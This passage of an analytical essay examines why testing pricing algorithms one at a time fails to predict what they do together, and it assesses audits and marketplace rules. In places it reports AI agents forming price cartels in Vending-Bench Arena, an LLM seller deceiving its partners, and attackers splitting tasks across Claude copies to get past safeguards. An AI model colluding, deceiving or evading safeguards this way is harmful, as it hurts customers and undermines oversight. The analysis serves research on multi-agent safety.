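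Interaction adds a problem that remains even when the tester is thorough and the company is honest. The argument has four steps:

1. In a test of one program, the tester decides where the program's inputs come from.
2. In a market, many of those inputs are the prices of rival programs, which respond to the program's own prices.
3. Together, the programs can therefore reach prices that never came up in the test.
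4. So even if every program passes its own test, the results do not limit what the programs will do together.

### The argument applied to three cases

The booksellers' programs match each of these steps. Both would have passed a test on ordinary competitor prices. On Amazon, each program took the other's latest price as its input, and those prices eventually rose into the millions, which no tester would have thought to include.

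The first step needs more careful wording for the Q-learning programs. Some of the nine scripted rivals that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used reacted to the trained program, so the testers had fixed those rivals' rules for reacting but not their prices. A tester who relied on these rivals would still have approved the Q-learning programs as nearly competitive, although the programs charged much higher prices when paired with their training partners.

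But the third step fails for these programs. Each one can face only 225 situations, so a tester can look up its response to all of them. The tester still cannot say where the market price will settle, because that also depends on the rival's table. Bordeebook's rule is even simpler, since one number describes its response to any price, but a tester who knows only that number cannot say whether the price will rise or fall.

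Untested situations are only part of the problem. Even a tester who knows how a program responds in every situation cannot predict the market price from that alone, because the price also depends on how rivals respond.

Language models have both problems. Nobody can list all the price histories, notes and messages that a model might receive, and its results depend on the other sellers in the market. In Lee's experiment, for example, Claude earned far more alongside Gemini than alongside DeepSeek. Copies of one model add another difficulty because they tend to act alike. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, submitting them up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A test of one agent would probably have shown that it was persistent,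 but not that several of them would overload the system.

### Properties that carry over to a group

The fourth step is too strong, because some tests of individual programs do limit the joint result. If no program ever charges more than $200, no combination of them will. Runaway prices are also impossible if each program changes its price by at most, say, 95 cents for every $1 change in its rival's, because any disturbance then shrinks as it passes back and forth. Bordeebook's program would have failed this test, since it raised its price by $1.27 for every $1 increase in its rival's.

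A stable price can still be a bad one. If two programs each charge 95% of the other's price plus $10, they will settle at $200 whether the product costs $5 or $150, and they would pass a test for stability in either case.

A test of a single pricing algorithm is more useful if the property it checks still holds when the algorithm interacts with others. A maximum price still holds, as does a limit on how strongly the algorithm responds, but charging a low price against scripted rivals does not guarantee low prices against other algorithms.

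### Objections to the argument

Anyone who knew both booksellers' rules could have predicted the spiral with one multiplication. Frozen Q-learning programs are just as predictable, since a computer can quickly follow two tables from all 225 starting points. The difficulty in these cases is that no single seller has both rules. Having both helps less with programs that keep learning and with language models. A tester generally has to run these together to find out what they do, and the results can differ from run to run.

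The seller's goal may also be at fault. A seller told to maximize long-run profit does what its owner asked when it keeps prices high, and its instructions don't mention the customers this harms. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. Changing one model's training can therefore prevent a problem that appears only in groups, although the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels again.

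But the goal does not explain every outcome. The booksellers presumably wanted to sell books, but their software set prices too high to attract buyers. In Lee's experiment, every seller had the same profit instruction, but some combinations of models earned close to the monopoly profit and others earned less than the competitive profit. A better instruction is also hard to write. For example, a seller can follow "Do not charge more than the competitive price" only if it knows that price.

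The most practical objection to joint tests is that they need the rivals' code, or a guess at it. Companies keep their pricing software secret, and competitors who showed each other their pricing rules would risk an antitrust investigation. An authority or a marketplace could hold the code for them, but the number of combinations grows fast as programs are added. Four models can fill a market of four sellers in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11. With 100 different programs, there are more than 4 million, and each software update creates new ones. Joint tests can therefore cover only a sample of the combinations, and their value depends on how well the tester chooses the rivals.

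### Limits on prices and inputs

A price cap would have stopped the textbook spiral, but it does little about moderately high prices. In the standard test market, a cap of 2 would not affect sellers who charge the monopoly price of 1.925. An authority that knew enough to set the cap at 1.50 would have little need to test the software. A cap may also influence the prices below it, as may have happened with the opening prices in Lee's study.

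*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could require automatic pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behavior crosses a threshold. The five-second trading halt during the flash crash was one such pause. A rule that paused any listing whose price doubled within a week would have stopped the booksellers after about three days. It would not stop two sellers who settle at 1.78, because that is only 21% above the competitive price.

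Another proposal is to break the feedback loop between algorithms by prohibiting those that base their prices on competitors' prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes this as Brown and MacKay's main recommendation, and it is stricter than the limits that MacKay and Weinstein proposed. But ignoring rivals' prices does not guarantee competitive prices. Of the programs that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained, only those that could not observe the rival's price kept their high prices with new rivals. The sellers in Baek and colleagues' model also ignored their rivals, and many ended up charging more than the competitive price.

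Changing the list of permitted prices also has uncertain effects. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Cartea and co-authors in which larger price steps hindered collusion, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found lower prices with smaller steps. The second result may reflect too little training. Even so, an authority could not choose a step size without knowing which software the sellers use.

### Auditing a seller's regret

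Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing a seller's actual record, so the inputs come from the market rather than the tester. Their audit measures how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, given what its rivals charged. They call this amount calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret described earlier.

For the audit, the seller's software has to record in every round the probability it gave to each permitted price, the price it drew, and the resulting sales.

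First, the auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the program had a 5% chance of choosing a price of 1.62, chose it, and sold to 57% of customers. The auditor divides 0.57 by 0.05 and enters sales of 11.4 for that price, and zero for every other price in that round. Each entry is far off by itself, but the average over many rounds is right, because an entry of 11.4 in 5% of rounds and zero in the rest averages 0.57.

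Second, for each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement price that would have earned the most and adds up the gains. If both sellers in the standard test market charge 1.78, either could earn about 0.03 more a round by charging 1.62 while the other stayed at 1.78. If both charge the competitive price, neither could earn more by switching to another price.

Third, because the auditor may not know the seller's cost, the auditor does the calculation for every plausible cost and uses the cost most favorable to the seller. Finally, the auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level.

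The audit avoids the dispute about punishment because it holds the rivals' prices fixed. A program fails the audit whether it charges 1.78 to avoid retaliation or because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices together approach a correlated equilibrium, a generalization of Nash equilibrium that allows sellers to respond to shared information such as the day of the week.

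Hartline and colleagues show that ordinary regret can also miss high prices when a seller has private information. In their example, one seller can recognize customers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

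#### The 2025 refinement

The original audit requires a program to have some chance of charging each permitted price in every round. Sellers may have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore lets sellers leave prices out, but the auditor makes the assumption least favorable to the seller about sales at those prices. For each omitted price, the auditor uses the estimated sales at the next lower price that the seller might have charged in that round. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

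This puts the burden of proof on the seller. Suppose a seller with a known cost of 1 always charges the competitive price of 1.473 and earns 0.223. The auditor assumes that a slightly lower price would have sold to everyone and earned about 0.47, so the seller fails even though its price is competitive. To pass, it would have to occasionally try a range of lower prices, down to about 1.22, where even selling to every customer would earn no more than 0.223.

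The refined audit can also work without the recorded probabilities. If a program changes its pricing slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared over a period.

#### How much data the audit needs

For both versions, a sufficient number of rounds is

T = ln(2k²/α) × 2 × (k × P/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of permitted prices, P the highest price, r the target level of regret, α the accepted chance of error, and π the smallest probability the program gives to any price it might charge. Take the standard test market with 15 prices up to 1.97, an error chance of 5%, at least a 1% chance for every price, and a target of 0.015, half the regret at 1.78. The formula then requires about 700 billion rounds, or more than 20,000 years at one price a second.

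The formula describes a worst case, in which demand may change in any way, and a practical audit might need far less data. The 2025 paper describes the requirement as large and the method as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. More experiments would shorten the audit, but they cost the seller money. Even a 1% chance of randomly selecting each of 15 prices means the program chooses at random in 15% of rounds.

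#### What passes and what fails

A seller can pass the test if the auditor overestimates its cost. In the standard test market, a price of 1.78 is the best response to a rival's price of 1.78 if the seller's unit cost is about 1.35. An auditor who considers that cost plausible will find no regret, even though the true cost is 1.

The 2025 paper shows the same effect in a simulation of two sellers that used Q-learning programs and had costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Their prices mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With an example threshold of 0.006, that seller would pass if the auditor accepted 0.30 as a plausible cost. This comparison leaves out the margin for error, which is about 150 if the accepted chance of error is 5%. Under the full rule, both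 sellers would fail for lack of data after a million rounds.

The paper proposes investigating the seller's costs. Suppliers could also help by making their software log the cost each seller enters. The 2024 paper mentions another gap: sellers can pass if they ignore information that would have led them to charge less.

The audit would also fail many sellers who are not colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good optimization software is readily available and a business has no good reason to use anything worse. This argument is less convincing for small shops with simple repricers. A rule such as "one cent below the cheapest offer" doesn't try prices at random, so a legal duty to pass the audit would in effect ban it.

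Finally, the audit evaluates what happened, not the program. If a program flips a coin to decide whether to collude and the coin comes up "compete," the seller passes. The audit can therefore detect harm in a market that is already running, but it cannot certify software before release. The 2025 paper describes Chassang and Ortner's alternative, in which a second program attached to the pricing software keeps certain kinds of regret low from the start.

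### Marketplace rules that favor price cutters

A marketplace can change sellers' incentives without examining their software. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices.

Such rules could work because they make undercutting more profitable. In the standard test market, when customers see both sellers and both charge 1.78, the best undercut raises a seller's profit by about 10%. If the marketplace instead shows each customer only the cheapest seller, and chooses at random when prices are equal, two sellers at 1.78 earn 0.28 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.74 then earns 0.55, nearly twice as much.

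But the same rule makes retaliation harsher, because the rival can take all the customers back in the next round. The critical discount factor for Friedman's strategy rises only from 0.39 to about 0.50, which patient software easily meets. A rule that also favors the price cutter in later rounds would weaken the retaliation. This fits Johnson and co-authors' finding that, with Q-learning programs, lowering prices could require rules that depend on past behavior and treat sellers unequally.

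Customers also lose choice when they see fewer offers. If the price stays at 1.78, the share who buy nothing rises from 17% to 29%, so the rule has to lower prices enough to make up for that loss. The rule also requires a marketplace that controls what customers see. Gas stations have no such marketplace. Amazon's Buy Box already favors cheap offers, yet Musolff found repricers there that raised prices by resetting them at night.

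### Re-matching before release

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose that before release, developers test frozen programs with unfamiliar partners and scripted rivals, force price changes in both directions, and search for the most profitable deviation. They argue that when a program performs well with its training partner, the result is a property of the pair and can't be attributed to the program alone.

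Re-matching a program with new partners would detect high prices that it keeps charging after the switch. It would probably identify Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs that saw only their own prices, and Frick's sellers that charged high prices whatever the rival did. A developer would need to test many partners, because results vary. Prices fell below the competitive level in 7.4% of the 2,000 matchings that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried.

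However, the test could be misleading if used to decide whether a program may be released. Most of the programs in those matchings would pass as nearly competitive, but high prices could return if their owners left learning on. Low prices among programs that did not train together and have stopped learning show that a program does not carry over collusion from its training, but they are weak evidence of what it will learn later. A better test would leave learning on for as long as the software will run in practice. That is feasible in a simulation, although the tester must again guess who the rivals will be and whether they learn too.

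### The pricing cases in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk use these cases as small examples of a broader concern. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will increasingly interact. They treat collusion in markets as the standard example of undesirable cooperation. They mention the textbook in a footnote as an amusing, harmless case, and call the flash crash one of the best-known examples of a feedback loop. They also identify other agents' behavior as a key source of distributional shift, which in machine learning means that inputs differ from those in training.

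The pricing cases support that last point well, but the report claims more about collusion in real markets than the studies do. It says the German results "strongly suggest" that algorithms adapted their strategies to collude, and it lists bol.com as a documented instance of algorithmic collusion. For the reasons given earlier, neither study established that algorithms colluded.

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues more generally that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. His main evidence comes from hacking. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude to split an operation into harmless-looking tasks and had other copies of the model carry them out. As with the booksellers, each part looked acceptable by itself. But unlike the booksellers, who did not plan their price spiral, the attackers divided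 the work deliberately to get past the safeguards.

Anderson's only example of pricing is the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. He adds that the safety documents developers publish with their models describe almost no other tests of several agents together. The one exception he names is a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats alignment as relative to a set of inputs. A system can behave as intended on every input it will receive, even if it would misbehave on others. This is an easier requirement to meet than good behavior on all possible inputs. Bordeebook's program, for example, may have done what its owner wanted as long as competitors charged ordinary prices.

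Designers cannot determine from the system alone which inputs it will receive, because those depend on other systems and on how they respond to this one. A program that has worked well for years can start to go wrong because a competitor has installed new software, even though nobody has changed the program's code.

The pricing cases are much weaker evidence for the dangers that mainly concern Carlsmith, which come from systems that plan, understand their situation and seek power in ways their designers did not intend. A rule that multiplies a price by 1.27 does none of this, and a Q-learning program has no concept of a rival. Neither resists correction, and when profnath's price fell, bordeebook's followed it down. The language models that proposed minimum prices did plan, and one deceived its partners, but they were pursuing profit, as instructed. The financial harm from high prices also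 has a limit, because sellers who go far above the monopoly price lose their customers.
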